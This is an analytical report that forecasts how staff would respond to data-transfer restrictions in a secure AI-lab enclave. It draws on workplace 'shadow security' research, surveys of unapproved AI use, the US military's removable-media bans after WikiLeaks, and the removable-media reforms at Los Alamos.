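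Suppose an hour's delay costs a researcher the equivalent of $100. A workaround would take her 15 minutes, or $25. She also sees a 1 percent chance of a penalty that she would pay $5,000 to avoid, which adds $50 and brings the workaround's cost to $75. At 90 requests a day, she can expect to spend 89 minutes waiting and in review, at a cost of about $150, so the workaround looks attractive. A fifth reviewer would cut the delay to 27 minutes and its cost to about $46, and she would do better to wait. Without the fifth reviewer, the delay at 94 requests a day would cost about $415, and she would be deterred only if she thought the chance of a penalty was above 8 percent.

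These dollar figures are invented, but they show which quantities a forecaster has to estimate. The cost per hour of delay probably varies most. A researcher waiting for a routine chart can do something else in the meantime, so she loses little time. If she is exploring a model's activations and each step depends on the last, a delay of 89 minutes per step limits her to about five steps in a working day. A stalled training run is far more expensive. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 16,000 idle chips cost the lab $32,000 an hour, or about $47,000 over 89 minutes. The lab pays for the idle chips, but the researcher's manager may ask her about the delay every half-hour.

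The rule also treats an impossible request as an endless delay. If no approved route exists for a transfer, hiring more reviewers won't help, and only the effort and risk of the workaround deter people from using it.

### How the rule compares with behaviour at work

Interviews support the idea that staff weigh security against the burden it puts on them. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The key factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees experienced or anticipated for themselves, and those they perceived for the organization. This is close to the decision rule, although 17 interviews can't establish how much weight each factor carries.

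A larger study gives more direct evidence that delays lead to workarounds. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with US and UK staff of one multinational company. "Shadow security" is their term for the measures that security-conscious employees devise when they think they can't comply with official policy. Of those interviewed, 47 described security rules that slowed their work, 53 described mechanisms that blocked it, and 38 said that slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions. Thirteen mentioned staff using colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long, and one recalled a team member who got access after about four months, when he was about to leave.

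All 118 people understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Nineteen said they had behaved securely when doing so took little time or effort or was part of another process, as the rule predicts for short delays.

The numbers count how many people raised a subject, not how often staff broke the rules. The company recruited volunteers through a newsletter, took the first 120 who replied and paid them the equivalent of $40. Its security chief promised not to identify or follow up on anyone, and the interviewers didn't press people to admit violations. Some participants may have held back, while people with complaints may have been more likely to volunteer. The study supports the idea that longer delays make workarounds more likely, but it doesn't show how many minutes of delay lead someone to use one.

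Unapproved use of AI tools is the best recent comparison, because it brings large benefits and takes almost no effort. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at all but one organisation described such use as widespread. Some reported that administrators with elevated permissions also used unapproved tools.

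The exception was an organisation that had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the rule, since blocking makes workarounds take more effort. It is also mildly encouraging for an enclave, whose isolation would block most of the easy routes. The study relies on what leaders had noticed or suspected, so an estimate such as one participant's "close to 80 or 90%" of people is an impression. Still, these operators are tightly regulated, so they are a more useful comparison than an ordinary office.

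Surveys of ordinary workplaces give lower but still substantial figures. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people that found 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing when they used it. The study's full report, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that 67 percent of employees in organisations that use AI thought it made work more efficient, while 35 percent said it had increased privacy and compliance risks. Many people evidently accept some risk for a clear benefit. But 44 percent would be a poor starting rate for an enclave, because it counts anyone who has ever broken an AI policy, however trivially, and most of these people don't handle secrets that a foreign state wants.

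The report's model of who uses AI at work suggests that the effort term matters. AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and skill in using it, was the strongest predictor of frequent use, with a coefficient of 0.46, compared with 0.09 for perceived performance benefits. This evidence is indirect, because the model doesn't separate approved from unapproved use. Still, AI lab staff are about as skilled as any workforce, and a workaround that is too hard for most office workers may take them very little effort.

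### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats every request as a separate decision, but irritation builds up. Beautement and colleagues' compliance budget is the limited effort and inconvenience that an employee will accept for the sake of security. Sasse adds in her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it accumulates over tasks. A researcher who has already dealt with an escort, a ban on her phone and two rejected programs may therefore refuse a 20-minute wait that she would have accepted on Monday morning. A forecast based only on the approval queue will underestimate the pressure on her.

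Employees can also respond without breaking any rule. Sasse lists staff who stop answering email from home, stop working with outside organisations or leave their jobs. Similarly, a researcher in a lab might drop a useful experiment or move to a competitor. Rules can therefore do a lot of harm to the research even when few violations are recorded.

Belief in the threat can hold people back even when they expect no punishment. In Kirlappos and colleagues' study, 21 participants said that knowing about past security incidents affected how they saw the need for security. A researcher who believes that a foreign state is trying to copy the model she works on has a reason to wait that the rule leaves out. A term on the right-hand side for the harm she thinks the workaround could do would fix this, but outsiders would struggle to estimate it. The term could also be too low even if she cares about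 security, because people often misjudge the risk. One interviewee copied files to an unencrypted drive and thought that deleting them afterwards made this nearly acceptable.

Some people don't know the rules. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of a software organisation, found that 41 of 65 respondents were not aware of any AI policy and another 18 were unclear on the details. The survey didn't establish whether a policy existed or whether anyone had broken it. An enclave's rules would be much more visible than an office AI policy, so researchers there seem unlikely to be completely unaware of them. It is more plausible that they would be confused about details, such as whether a summary of protected results counts as protected.

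Group norms can encourage secure behavior or undermine it. Twenty participants in the shadow security study said that colleagues' reminders and reactions encouraged them to behave securely. But 57 said they learned what security required through their manager or colleagues, and the three managers in the sample had received no security training. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that line managers were complicit in shadow security because they, like their staff, valued productivity more. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) found a similar tolerance in interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. One participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use a few times, provided people seemed to be using it responsibly. Several participants also relied on AI to get around barriers in their work, so the same ban can burden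 one employee far more than another.

When a manager ignores a workaround, the whole team thinks getting caught is less likely. The perceived risk falls further as more people use workarounds, because an employer can't easily discipline a large part of its staff, and Kirlappos and colleagues argue that unenforced sanctions don't deter people. The first workaround in a team may therefore be the hardest to start. Later ones take less effort because a colleague has already shown that the method works and gone unpunished.

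Workarounds also shorten the queue for researchers who still use it. If 14 of the 94 daily requests in the example go through a shadow channel, the mean wait for the other 80 falls from 3.8 hours to 20 minutes. If researchers follow only the decision rule, evasion should level off at a minority of requests, because waiting soon becomes the better choice for everyone else. A manager who tracks only the average wait will think the problem has gone away, even though some requests still bypass the queue.

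Use of the channel probably would not fall once the lab had fixed the delay, because researchers would be in the habit of using it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' participants described unapproved AI use that began before their employers offered official tools and continued afterwards. If a lab leaves its review desk short-staffed for a quarter, some of its researchers may have stopped submitting requests by the time it hires the fifth reviewer.

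## What military transfer bans led to

The studies of office workers help explain why people evade rules that slow them down, but few offices ban transfers outright. The US military has repeatedly banned them on networks with hundreds of thousands of users, and it has published enough about the results for forecasters to use these bans as a first reference class. The best-documented ban covers SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network.

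In *Joint Statement for the Record*, written for a Senate hearing, Takai and Ferguson (2011) compare SIPRNet to a classified internet. Teresa Takai was the Defense Department's chief information officer, and Thomas Ferguson was a senior intelligence official there. The network then linked about 2,000 locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 users, all of whom needed a secret-level clearance. Physical protection and encryption kept it apart from other networks. Where no cross-domain solution worked, staff who needed SIPRNet data on an ally's system or a weapons platform carried it there on a disc or drive.

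### The thumb-drive ban of 2008

In November 2008, US Strategic Command banned USB flash media because a virus was spreading through military networks, according to Defense One's *Air Force bans use of removable media, under threat of court martial* (2010). Like a cap on outbound transfers, the ban took away a convenient way to move files, though its aim was to keep malicious software out rather than to keep data in.

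Nextgov's *Defense bans use of removable storage devices* (2008) quotes an internal message in which a command ordered its tens of thousands of users to stop using removable media immediately. The message said that network staff would start blocking the ports on their workstations that night, 14 November. The ban still applied to any port that worked afterwards, so for some users it depended on obedience alone.

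Strategic Command relaxed the rule 15 months later, in an order of 12 February 2010 that allowed limited use of the devices under strict conditions. Andersen Air Force Base's *DOD removable media use to be allowed again under strict controls* reports that, in the meantime, users had turned to "alternative means" of moving data between machines. Some of those means may have been legitimate.

The Air Force did not relax its own rule at once. Hoggatt (2010), in *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*, reported in March that the service would keep its ban until it had written its own procedures. An officer says in Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Thumb drives, flash media still prohibited on Air Force Network* that even then the Air Force would authorize the devices only for mission-critical needs. People can therefore wait a while to benefit from a central decision to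 loosen a rule.

Meanwhile, troops in war zones could still write to CDs. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used them to copy the documents that WikiLeaks began publishing in July 2010. *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012) records a hearing in which a senator assumes that Manning used a thumb drive. Ferguson corrects him and adds that thumb drives "have been shut off for some time".

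Manning meant to disclose the documents, so this was not a workaround, but other soldiers used the same route for their work. Ferguson explained that the military had knowingly accepted the risk so that troops could download SIPRNet data and carry it quickly to other systems, including those of allies. Many U.S. agencies had closed such ports a decade or more earlier.

The thumb-drive ban left CDs available for transferring files. Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, began disabling CD and DVD writing only in September 2010, nearly two years after the ban. This doesn't show that the ban pushed people onto CDs, since they may have used them all along.

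### The order of November 2010

Defense Secretary Robert Gates commissioned two reviews on 12 August 2010, shortly after the first WikiLeaks release. According to Takai and Ferguson, the reviews found that forward-deployed units relied too heavily on removable storage and that the department had little ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. Better detection would take time, and stopping the machines from writing to discs and drives was the "most expedient remedy".

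US Cyber Command issued the order, CTO 10-133, on 27 November. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010) explains it to the organizations the agency served. All Defense Department organizations had to immediately disable writing to removable media by default on every SIPRNet machine. The order covered CDs, DVDs, memory cards, tapes, flash drives and removable hard drives, which closed the gap left by the 2008 ban. The agency disabled writing on its own machines on 8 December, 11 days later.

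The same notice states that unauthorized data transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks using removable media. This is the closest thing to an official admission that shadow channels were common, but forecasters have reason not to rely on it heavily. Defense One quotes almost the same sentence from an Air Force order of 3 December, so both services were probably repeating one original. The statement also gives no number and doesn't distinguish soldiers trying to save time from spies.

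The Air Force went further than Cyber Command and told its staff to stop using removable media on SIPRNet systems, under threat of court martial. CBS News' *Military Bans Removable Media after WikiLeaks* reports that the other branches received similar directives. SlashGear's *US Military Force Removable Media Lock-Down To Prevent WikiLeaks Sequel* reports that the Air Force conceded in its order that users would have difficulty moving data for operational needs, which could slow their work. One anonymous military source complained that their tools were being taken away.

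### How approved transfers worked

The ban allowed exceptions from the start. The army agency's notice announcing the shutdown included instructions for requesting one and a telephone number for critical needs outside office hours. A request had to name the people and machines involved and describe a valid mission requirement. Only the agency's executive director could approve requests, case by case.

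Contractors faced a complete stop first. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* sets out the steps for private companies with SIPRNet access:

1. Tell all employees that transfers from SIPRNet are suspended until the service approves the company's new procedures.
2. Disable writing, test that it no longer works, and record how each machine was changed.
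3. List the employees who need write access and get a letter from the government customer accepting the risk. A new employee who needs access requires a new letter.
4. Keep a logbook of every document transferred.

The logbook must include when the transfer happened, the document's subject, type and size, which computer wrote it, who performed the transfer and who asked for it. An auditor could use it to spot someone whose colleagues keep moving data on their behalf. The checklist gives no expected wait for approval. Until approval came, staff with urgent transfers faced something close to the endless delay that makes workarounds most attractive.

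The Defense Department preferred that people move data off its network at kiosks, which were supervised computers in central locations. *Wikileaks* (2010), an email that Pentagon public affairs official Bryan Whitman sent to colleagues on 28 November, says that organizations would have a limited number of these machines and that two people would handle each transfer from a classified system to an unclassified one. Security software reported in real time every write on the permitted machines and any attempt to write on other machines.

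Ferguson told the Senate that troops could "still move at the same speed" with kiosks and two-person handling. He was one of the officials responsible for the change, and he gave no measurements. His claim is plausible only if the kiosks had enough staff to spare two people for each transfer. The Air Force's warning about timeliness is evidence against his claim, but the Air Force wrote it before anyone had seen the results.

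Closing a transfer route does little harm when an approved one already carries most of the traffic. The State Department protected its own documents in this less disruptive way. It cut SIPRNet off from a database of some 250,000 diplomatic cables, but while building that database it had sent 2.4 million cables to other agencies through other systems. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, told the Senate that it continued to share at the same rate.

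### How many machines kept write access

In their statement of 10 March 2011, Takai and Ferguson said that less than four months after the order, the department had disabled writing on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. The remaining machines kept the ability to write "for operational reasons". Takai added in her spoken testimony that these were largely in deployed areas.

Some press accounts misreported the share of computers that could still write to removable media. Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened* gives it as 12 percent of the computers in combat zones, but in the written testimony the 12 percent applies to the whole network. Since the exceptions were mostly in deployed areas, the share there must have been higher than 12 percent, unless most SIPRNet machines were also in deployed areas.

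The number of write-enabled machines is less certain. A Federal Times report, reposted by Vulners, puts the total number of computers at "some 220,000", and 12 percent of that is about 26,000. Neither the written statement nor the witnesses' spoken testimony gives a total to check this against. If the estimate is right, the network averaged 13 write-enabled machines for each of its 2,000 locations, which seems a lot for a system of central kiosks.

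The average also doesn't show how much the rate could vary depending on the work. The table is based on the assumption that three quarters of the write-enabled machines were in deployed areas, which is one way to read "largely". The shares of all machines in those areas are also assumptions.

| Share of all machines in deployed areas | Machines there with write access | Machines elsewhere with write access |
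|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 3% |
| 20% | 45% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 4% |

In every row, write access is rare outside the war zones and common inside them. A forecast of 12 percent for every group would be wrong for nearly all of them.

Takai and Ferguson's statement gives only the current figure, 12 percent, so it is also unclear whether the share was rising or falling. It could have been rising as commanders approved more requests, or falling as units that had never lost write access moved over to kiosks. The figure therefore can't show that the ban was eroding.

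### What the exceptions say about the ban

This record gives some reason to doubt that an enclave would stay closed. Takai and Ferguson say the department judged the ban's effect on operations acceptable provided that "a small number of computers" could still write to removable media, but by March 2011 about one machine in eight could. The exceptions were concentrated where delay did the most harm. At the hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman described troops using information from one raid to plan another within an hour. A commander working at that pace would have had a strong case for an exception, and an official far from the fighting would have found it hard to refuse.

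There is also a strong case that the ban worked. The department removed write access from about 88 percent of machines on a worldwide network in under four months, during two wars. Takai and Ferguson say that the remaining machines were under strict controls, such as kiosks with two-person handling, and that the security software reported each write. Copying a large set of files unnoticed would have been harder on one of these machines in March 2011 than on an ordinary machine in Iraq a year earlier.

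However, the 88 percent probably makes the ban look more successful than it was. Many of those machines belonged to people who seldom needed to write a disc, and some agencies in the United States had blocked disc writing years before. People have no reason to work around the loss of a function they don't use. The default held best where it caused the least inconvenience. It faced a harder test in the deployed areas, where exceptions were most common.

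On balance, the record supports a forecast that a strict transfer rule can survive as the default while a substantial minority of machines get exceptions within months. It gives less support to plans that rely on exceptions staying rare among people with urgent work. The 12 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for the average across an organization, before adjusting for the differences between a lab and an army, but it is too low for teams that move data every day.

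### The ban after fifteen years

Whitman's email described the write ban as a "temporary technical solution", but it has outlasted most of the equipment it first applied to. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department compliance check dated 17 June 2026, still requires inspectors to confirm that SIPRNet machines can't write to removable media by default. The wording has barely changed since the version in STIG Viewer (2013).

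The idea also spread beyond SIPRNet. In an advisory memorandum, CNSS, the US government's committee on national security systems, urged operators of all such systems to disable writing unless an appropriate authority had approved it.

The exceptions have lasted as long as the ban. Under the 2026 check, a senior official must approve every person who may transfer data from SIPRNet, and a security manager must keep the list. Inspectors also check for written procedures on using removable media. They are not asked to check whether approvals expire or how many names are on the list, so a list could grow for years and still pass. An organization can therefore end up with standing exceptions that no one decided to have. Anthropic's permissions for access to weights expire automatically, which avoids that problem.

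Approval has also become ordinary office work. Staff can use a Pentagon form, Washington Headquarters Services' *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval*, to ask for write access, change it or have it deactivated. A standard form makes the approved route easier to find, which should reduce the pressure to work around the rules, but it may also make exceptions seem more routine.

The 2026 check doesn't apply to short-term tactical operations or other contingencies where fixed facilities are missing or unusable. The exemption is sensible, but even perfect inspection results would not cover transfers made in the conditions where people have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

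### Snowden and the problem of trusted staff

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, took classified documents from a site in Hawaii. emptywheel's blog post *DOD in 2015 after next big leak no more removable media* (2013) quotes a press report in which US officials said he had used a thumb drive, a device the agency supposedly barred. The post presents this as the third round of a cycle in which the government bans removable media and then suffers another leak.

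Snowden was a system administrator with wide access to the agency's networks and presumably a good understanding of how it monitored them. Either his job came with permission to use such devices and he abused that exception, or it didn't and the agency's equipment failed to enforce the rule on him. A lab would need different remedies for these two failures, but in both cases the rule was weakest against someone who ran the systems.

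Monitoring didn't prevent the theft, but it helped investigators afterwards. An official said they knew how many documents Snowden had downloaded and from which server. Two years earlier, Takai and Ferguson had argued in written answers to the Senate that merely knowing about the new SIPRNet monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief". Extracts from these answers, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), include a less confident assessment from Corin Stone, an official in the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. She wrote that the FBI and CIA had robust programmes for tracking what their users did, the NSA and some other agencies were still developing theirs, and others lagged behind.

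Snowden's case shows that the chance of getting caught may not stop someone who intends to go public anyway. It doesn't prove that deterrence failed in general, since people deterred by monitoring never appear in the news.

### When the approval is only on paper

In December 2014, 18 months after Snowden's disclosures, the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit *Navy Commands Need to Improve Logical and Physical Controls* concluded that navy commands were not effectively protecting the points where users connect to SIPRNet. Part of the evidence concerned the forms that a security manager must sign before a user gets access.

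At one command, the auditors asked for the forms of 32 people. The manager produced 28 and couldn't explain what had happened to the other four. One of the 28 lacked her signature, and her signatures on the other 27 were dated the day she gave the forms to the auditors. She was responsible for about 3,000 users and said she had not completed and approved the forms as they came in. A second command produced all 41 forms that the auditors requested, and they found fault with only two, both over training.

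These forms gave people access to the network, not permission to take data out of it, so the audit can't show how often unauthorized transfers happened. This manager was overloaded, but users didn't have to wait because they received access before she signed. The queueing model leaves out this outcome, and a forecaster who looked only at waiting times would have judged her office efficient.

The same could happen with dual authorization at a lab. If approvals stay fast while requests multiply, reviewers may have enough capacity, or they may have stopped reviewing. The auditors could tell which from the dates on the forms, a simple check that needs no new technology. The difference between the two commands also suggests that compliance depends heavily on local management, so one site's compliance rate shouldn't be used to represent an entire organization.

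### What the military figures leave out

The most serious limitation of the 12 percent figure is that it counts machines rather than people. The 26,000 write-enabled machines would have served about 6 percent of SIPRNet's users if each served one person, but more than half if each was a kiosk shared by ten. The figure is therefore consistent with either a tight restriction or a rule that only made most people walk to a shared machine. It also doesn't measure how much data left the network, which is what matters for an outbound cap.

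The 12 percent figure also leaves out shadow channels. It covers only machines with official permission, so it doesn't show how common unauthorized transfers were. The only evidence on that is the statement that they "routinely occur", which predates the ban's effects. A forecaster can fairly conclude that such transfers were common enough to worry commanders, but not what share of users made them.

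Known breaches don't show how often people broke the transfer bans just to get their work done. Manning and Snowden became famous because newspapers published what they took, but an officer who copied a map onto an unapproved disc to finish a briefing would not have made the news. Dividing the number of famous leakers by the number of users would give a very low rate, but it would measure leaking rather than this kind of workaround.

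Before the ban, the military had few ways to detect the officer with the disc. Ferguson said that when Manning copied the files, the monitoring software ran on about 40 percent of systems in the continental United States and was not available in the war zones, where troops relied most on removable storage. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD News Briefing with Secretary Gates and Adm. Mullen from the Pentagon* (2010), Gates said the rollout was about 60 percent complete by late November 2010, mostly in the United States. Even if fully deployed, the software would miss transfers that don't involve writing to removable media.

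However, the software reports every attempt at an unauthorized write, so the department could produce the number forecasters need most by comparing attempts per user before and after a kiosk opened nearby, or between units with short and long waits. A drop in attempts would suggest that a faster approved route reduces evasion, though some users might have moved to channels the software can't detect. Takai and Ferguson's statement describes the reports but doesn't include the number of attempts.

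## What happened to scientists and programmers in closed environments

Most SIPRNet users carried finished files from one place to another. AI researchers work more like weapons scientists, who run a simulation, argue about the result and change the code, or like programmers who build software on networks without an internet connection. These two groups form a second reference class, along with analysts of confidential medical and business records, who study data that they may never take away.

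The richest record comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs and still works on the US nuclear arsenal. Its managers have had to balance secrecy against research since 1943. A series of security scandals from 1999 to 2006 led to audits that described in unusual detail how its staff worked.

### The wartime colloquium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided it into compartments. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The scientists, who were used to exchanging ideas freely, rebelled. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted on weekly colloquia where they could discuss each other's problems.

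According to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, although Los Alamos needed this information badly.

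Inside the laboratory, people could get access to secret documents fairly easily. Group leaders could release specific pieces of information, and a division leader could give any cleared person general access by writing a recommendation. The library kept a list of those with general access. The people who granted access therefore understood the work and were affected by the delays themselves. By contrast, when an army agency disabled disc writing in 2010, only its executive director could approve exceptions.

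The colloquium was a standing exception that researchers won openly, through a director whom Groves could not easily replace, and it became a weekly tradition. Klaus Fuchs was allowed to attend because he was a physicist, and nobody knew then that he was passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The histories don't measure how much time the colloquium saved, and few research directors have had Oppenheimer's bargaining power. Still, the case suggests that elite researchers will first try to change a rule that blocks their work, and that they may succeed for exchanges within a site but fail for exchanges between sites.

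### Two missing disks and a ten-month shutdown

Sixty years later, the dispute at Los Alamos was about moving data. Scientists kept classified files on removable media, such as disks and portable hard drives, and passed them between buildings spread over about 40 square miles. In 2003 the laboratory had more than 80,000 of these items, and staff had to track each one that held the most sensitive material.

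On 7 July 2004, Los Alamos reported two disks missing, after similar incidents in the previous seven months. Its director, G. Peter Nanos, addressed all staff that day. *Los Alamos security breach prompts crackdown* (Route Fifty, 2004) reports that he warned anyone who found security "trivial or inconvenient" to look for another job. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student. Nanos stopped all work with classified removable media on 15 July and suspended all but critical activities at the laboratory the next day.

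GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, explains that the two disks had never existed, although the inventory contained numbers for them. The employees responsible later falsified the records to cover up the error. Like the navy security manager who signed 27 access forms on the day of an audit, they worked to make the paperwork look right. A lab that counts drives or approvals needs to check a sample to confirm that the drives exist and that the approvals followed actual reviews.

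Managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. The 341 low-risk ones, including office work and unclassified computing, restarted by mid-August. Work with removable media was in the highest-risk group, and each restart needed approval from the deputy secretary of energy. The last media library reopened on 27 January 2005, 28 weeks after the shutdown began. A few hazardous activities stayed under special oversight until May.

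Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratory, calculated an upper limit of $370 million. GAO considered neither figure accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how much time employees spent on the shutdown. Both figures also include the cost of responding to safety problems, so they greatly overstate the cost of the dispute over disks.

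A narrower stoppage at other sites gives a better idea of that cost. On 23 July the Energy Department told all its facilities to stop using their most sensitive removable media until they had counted and secured it. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and the facilities reported a total cost of $13.2 million, mostly estimated. The figure excludes Los Alamos because nobody could separate its media costs from its other costs.

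### How the weapons scientists kept working

For a forecaster, the most useful part of the audit is its account of what programme managers did while they waited.

- They obtained exceptions. Preparations for explosive tests of the W76 warhead continued under federal supervision, and one of the tests took place during the shutdown.
- They moved the work. Los Alamos scientists travelled to three other weapons sites and completed tests for the B61 bomb under those sites' safety approvals. The laboratory also sent accelerator testing to Lawrence Berkeley and Lawrence Livermore.
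- They changed the order of the work. Teams brought low-risk tasks forward, and some scientists wrote papers or cleared old backlogs.
- They found substitutes for the media. The B61 team created what GAO calls "work-arounds" to give the Air Force information that normally sat on removable media.

The auditors list all of these as recovery measures, so managers presumably approved them. The auditors asked officials how their programmes had caught up, and few people would answer by admitting to an unauthorized channel, so the list can't show that unauthorized transfers were rare. It does show that skilled staff with a deadline have many legitimate ways to keep working, and that moving the work elsewhere is an early one. AI researchers seem to behave similarly, judging by the week in August 2026 when OpenAI restricted Astra and most of the freed computing went to other models.

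The delays were mostly temporary. Los Alamos scientists could do no classified computing for about two months, even though the supercomputers kept running for other laboratories. Simulation teams missed three of their 13 milestones for the year, and staff consistently worked overtime to recover. The W76 programme entered production three months late. Programme managers said almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, though several had done so by giving up time set aside for analysing test results or fixing unexpected problems, a loss that delivery dates alone would not reveal.

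Discipline did little to change the attitudes behind the incidents. A 2001 report to the laboratory's management had found that employees saw excessive safety, security and environmental rules as an obstacle to their science. After the shutdown, staff still ignored safety procedures in at least three serious incidents. One employee inhaled acid fumes and went to hospital but did not report it for seven weeks. These incidents involved safety rules rather than security rules, but the same staff had to follow both.

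### Eight years to remove the disks

The Energy Department's alternative to guarding disks was to use diskless workstations, which work on files held on a central server. These store nothing locally, so there is no disk to lose or carry out.

According to Network Computing's *Watchdog* (2004), the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, claimed that after a meeting of laboratory computing chiefs in August 2000, officials rejected a proposal to eliminate classified removable media. In May 2004, two months before the shutdown, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham called for secure diskless workstations at all the department's laboratories within five years. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004) notes that some experts thought five years might be too long to wait, while others doubted it would be enough.

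Los Alamos first reduced the number of disks. After the losses of 2003, it copied files to secure networks and destroyed the originals, which left about 35,000. During the shutdown it destroyed another 15,000 and put the rest in 20 central libraries run by security specialists, who had to count everything daily. In February 2005, within about a month of the last library's reopening, NNSA allowed weekly counts instead.

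The change from daily to weekly counts may have been sensible. Specialists in 20 locked libraries were less likely to lose a disk than scientists in hundreds of offices, and counting 20,000 objects every day takes a lot of labour that could be used elsewhere. Scoring every relaxation as a failure would misjudge this one. A better test is whether the rule still serves its purpose, and a weekly count still limits how long a loss can go unnoticed.

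### What an ordinary vault room looked like in 2006

In October 2006, local police found several hundred pages of what appeared to be laboratory documents and a flash drive with classified files at the home of a contractor's former employee. She had scanned classified documents in one of the laboratory's vault-type rooms.

*Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes daily practice better than any of the other records here. The staff of Gregory Friedman, then the Energy Department's inspector general, interviewed more than 80 people for it. They concluded that the employee had apparently consciously decided to disregard her training, so her actions don't count as a workaround, but several things her colleagues had done earlier do.

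The contractor brought in three of its own scanners, which the room's security plan didn't include and federal officials never approved. The person who installed one of them judged that it posed no risk, skipped the required test, didn't tell a superior and left the plan unchanged. Workers without administrator rights routinely opened the computer racks to reset machines that had stopped responding. Everyone in the room could use a classified printer, whether or not their job involved printing.

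Each shortcut saved someone a wait or a form, and none required bad intentions. Together they gave a dishonest employee an easier route.

After a scientist removed classified data in 1999, the energy secretary ordered Los Alamos and similar sites to make it physically impossible to move classified information to unclassified devices. Seven years later, nobody had disabled the ports on the classified computers in that vault room, and many of the laboratory's more than 2,700 classified work areas had the same problem. Friedman found that policies were missing, contradictory or unenforced, and that federal reviewers hadn't checked thoroughly enough.

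In the scanning project, one of 95 such efforts, Los Alamos was turning paper into a searchable electronic archive for its weapons researchers, which should have reduced the need to handle documents. Work that makes a closed environment more useful can bring in temporary staff and unfamiliar equipment, so the risk may rise before it falls.

### The diskless conversion

The 2006 theft finally led to some enforcement of the old plan. The energy secretary issued a compliance order in July 2007, and the department required diskless classified computing by 30 September 2008. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (2008), the project's head said in March that the laboratory was on target. Staff in classified offices would no longer be able to write to portable media, and all writable media would stay in access-controlled locations.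 The project initially received no extra money.

Some people applied for exemptions. Reviewers asked whether the laboratory could do without the workstation, whether the person could do the job somewhere else, whether the need justified the expense, and whether the exemption had to be permanent. Showing only that the work was important, as a commander in Iraq could easily have done, would have answered at most one of these questions. The bulletin doesn't report how many people applied or succeeded, so there is no figure to compare with the military's 12 percent.

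In return, the laboratory extended its classified network to more buildings and opened a "super vault", where security specialists looked after media and handled classified printing, scanning, faxing and mail. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that the vault held 65 percent of the most sensitive media. The number of these media in active use fell from a peak of 87,000 in 2003 to about 4,300 by March 2008.

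This is the strongest result in the Los Alamos record, but it needs two qualifications. Another 6,500 or so pieces held less sensitive classified data and didn't need individual tracking. The figures also count objects rather than transfers. One disk in a busy library can carry more data in a week than a thousand forgotten in a safe, and many of the disks that staff destroyed were probably forgotten ones.

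Laboratory officials told GAO that moving files from disks to a network replaced a physical risk with a cyber risk, which they said they could contain by protecting the network. A year later, GAO's *Information Security* (2009) found significant weaknesses on that network. Staff didn't always manage passwords securely, and users had more access than their duties required. The auditors doubted that the laboratory could sustain its improvements, because it had not consistently done so before.

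The replacement was also expensive. Annual spending on the classified network rose from about $20 million in 2001 to $80 million in 2008, in 2009 dollars. The 2008 figure is about $21,000 for each of the network's roughly 3,800 users. It covers the whole network, not only its security, and Los Alamos would have spent some of it anyway. Even so, the increase suggests that banning transfers may require more spending in other parts of the budget.

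Rules were harder to enforce off-site. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that a research partner of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had not disabled the writing ports on classified computers at its own premises, although the rules required it to.

### Programmers on classified networks

Programmers on isolated networks mostly have trouble bringing software in. Modern software depends on packages, ready-made pieces of code that a developer would normally download in seconds. On an isolated network, someone has to bring in and check each package and every update. The finished program then needs an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the risk of running it. These steps can take a programmer much more time than writing the code.

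The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advised the Pentagon, argued in its 2019 study *Software Is Never Done* that speed and cycle time are the most important measures for managing software. Among other changes, it wanted defence organizations to accept each other's security approvals, so that a program approved once didn't have to repeat the process for the next network.

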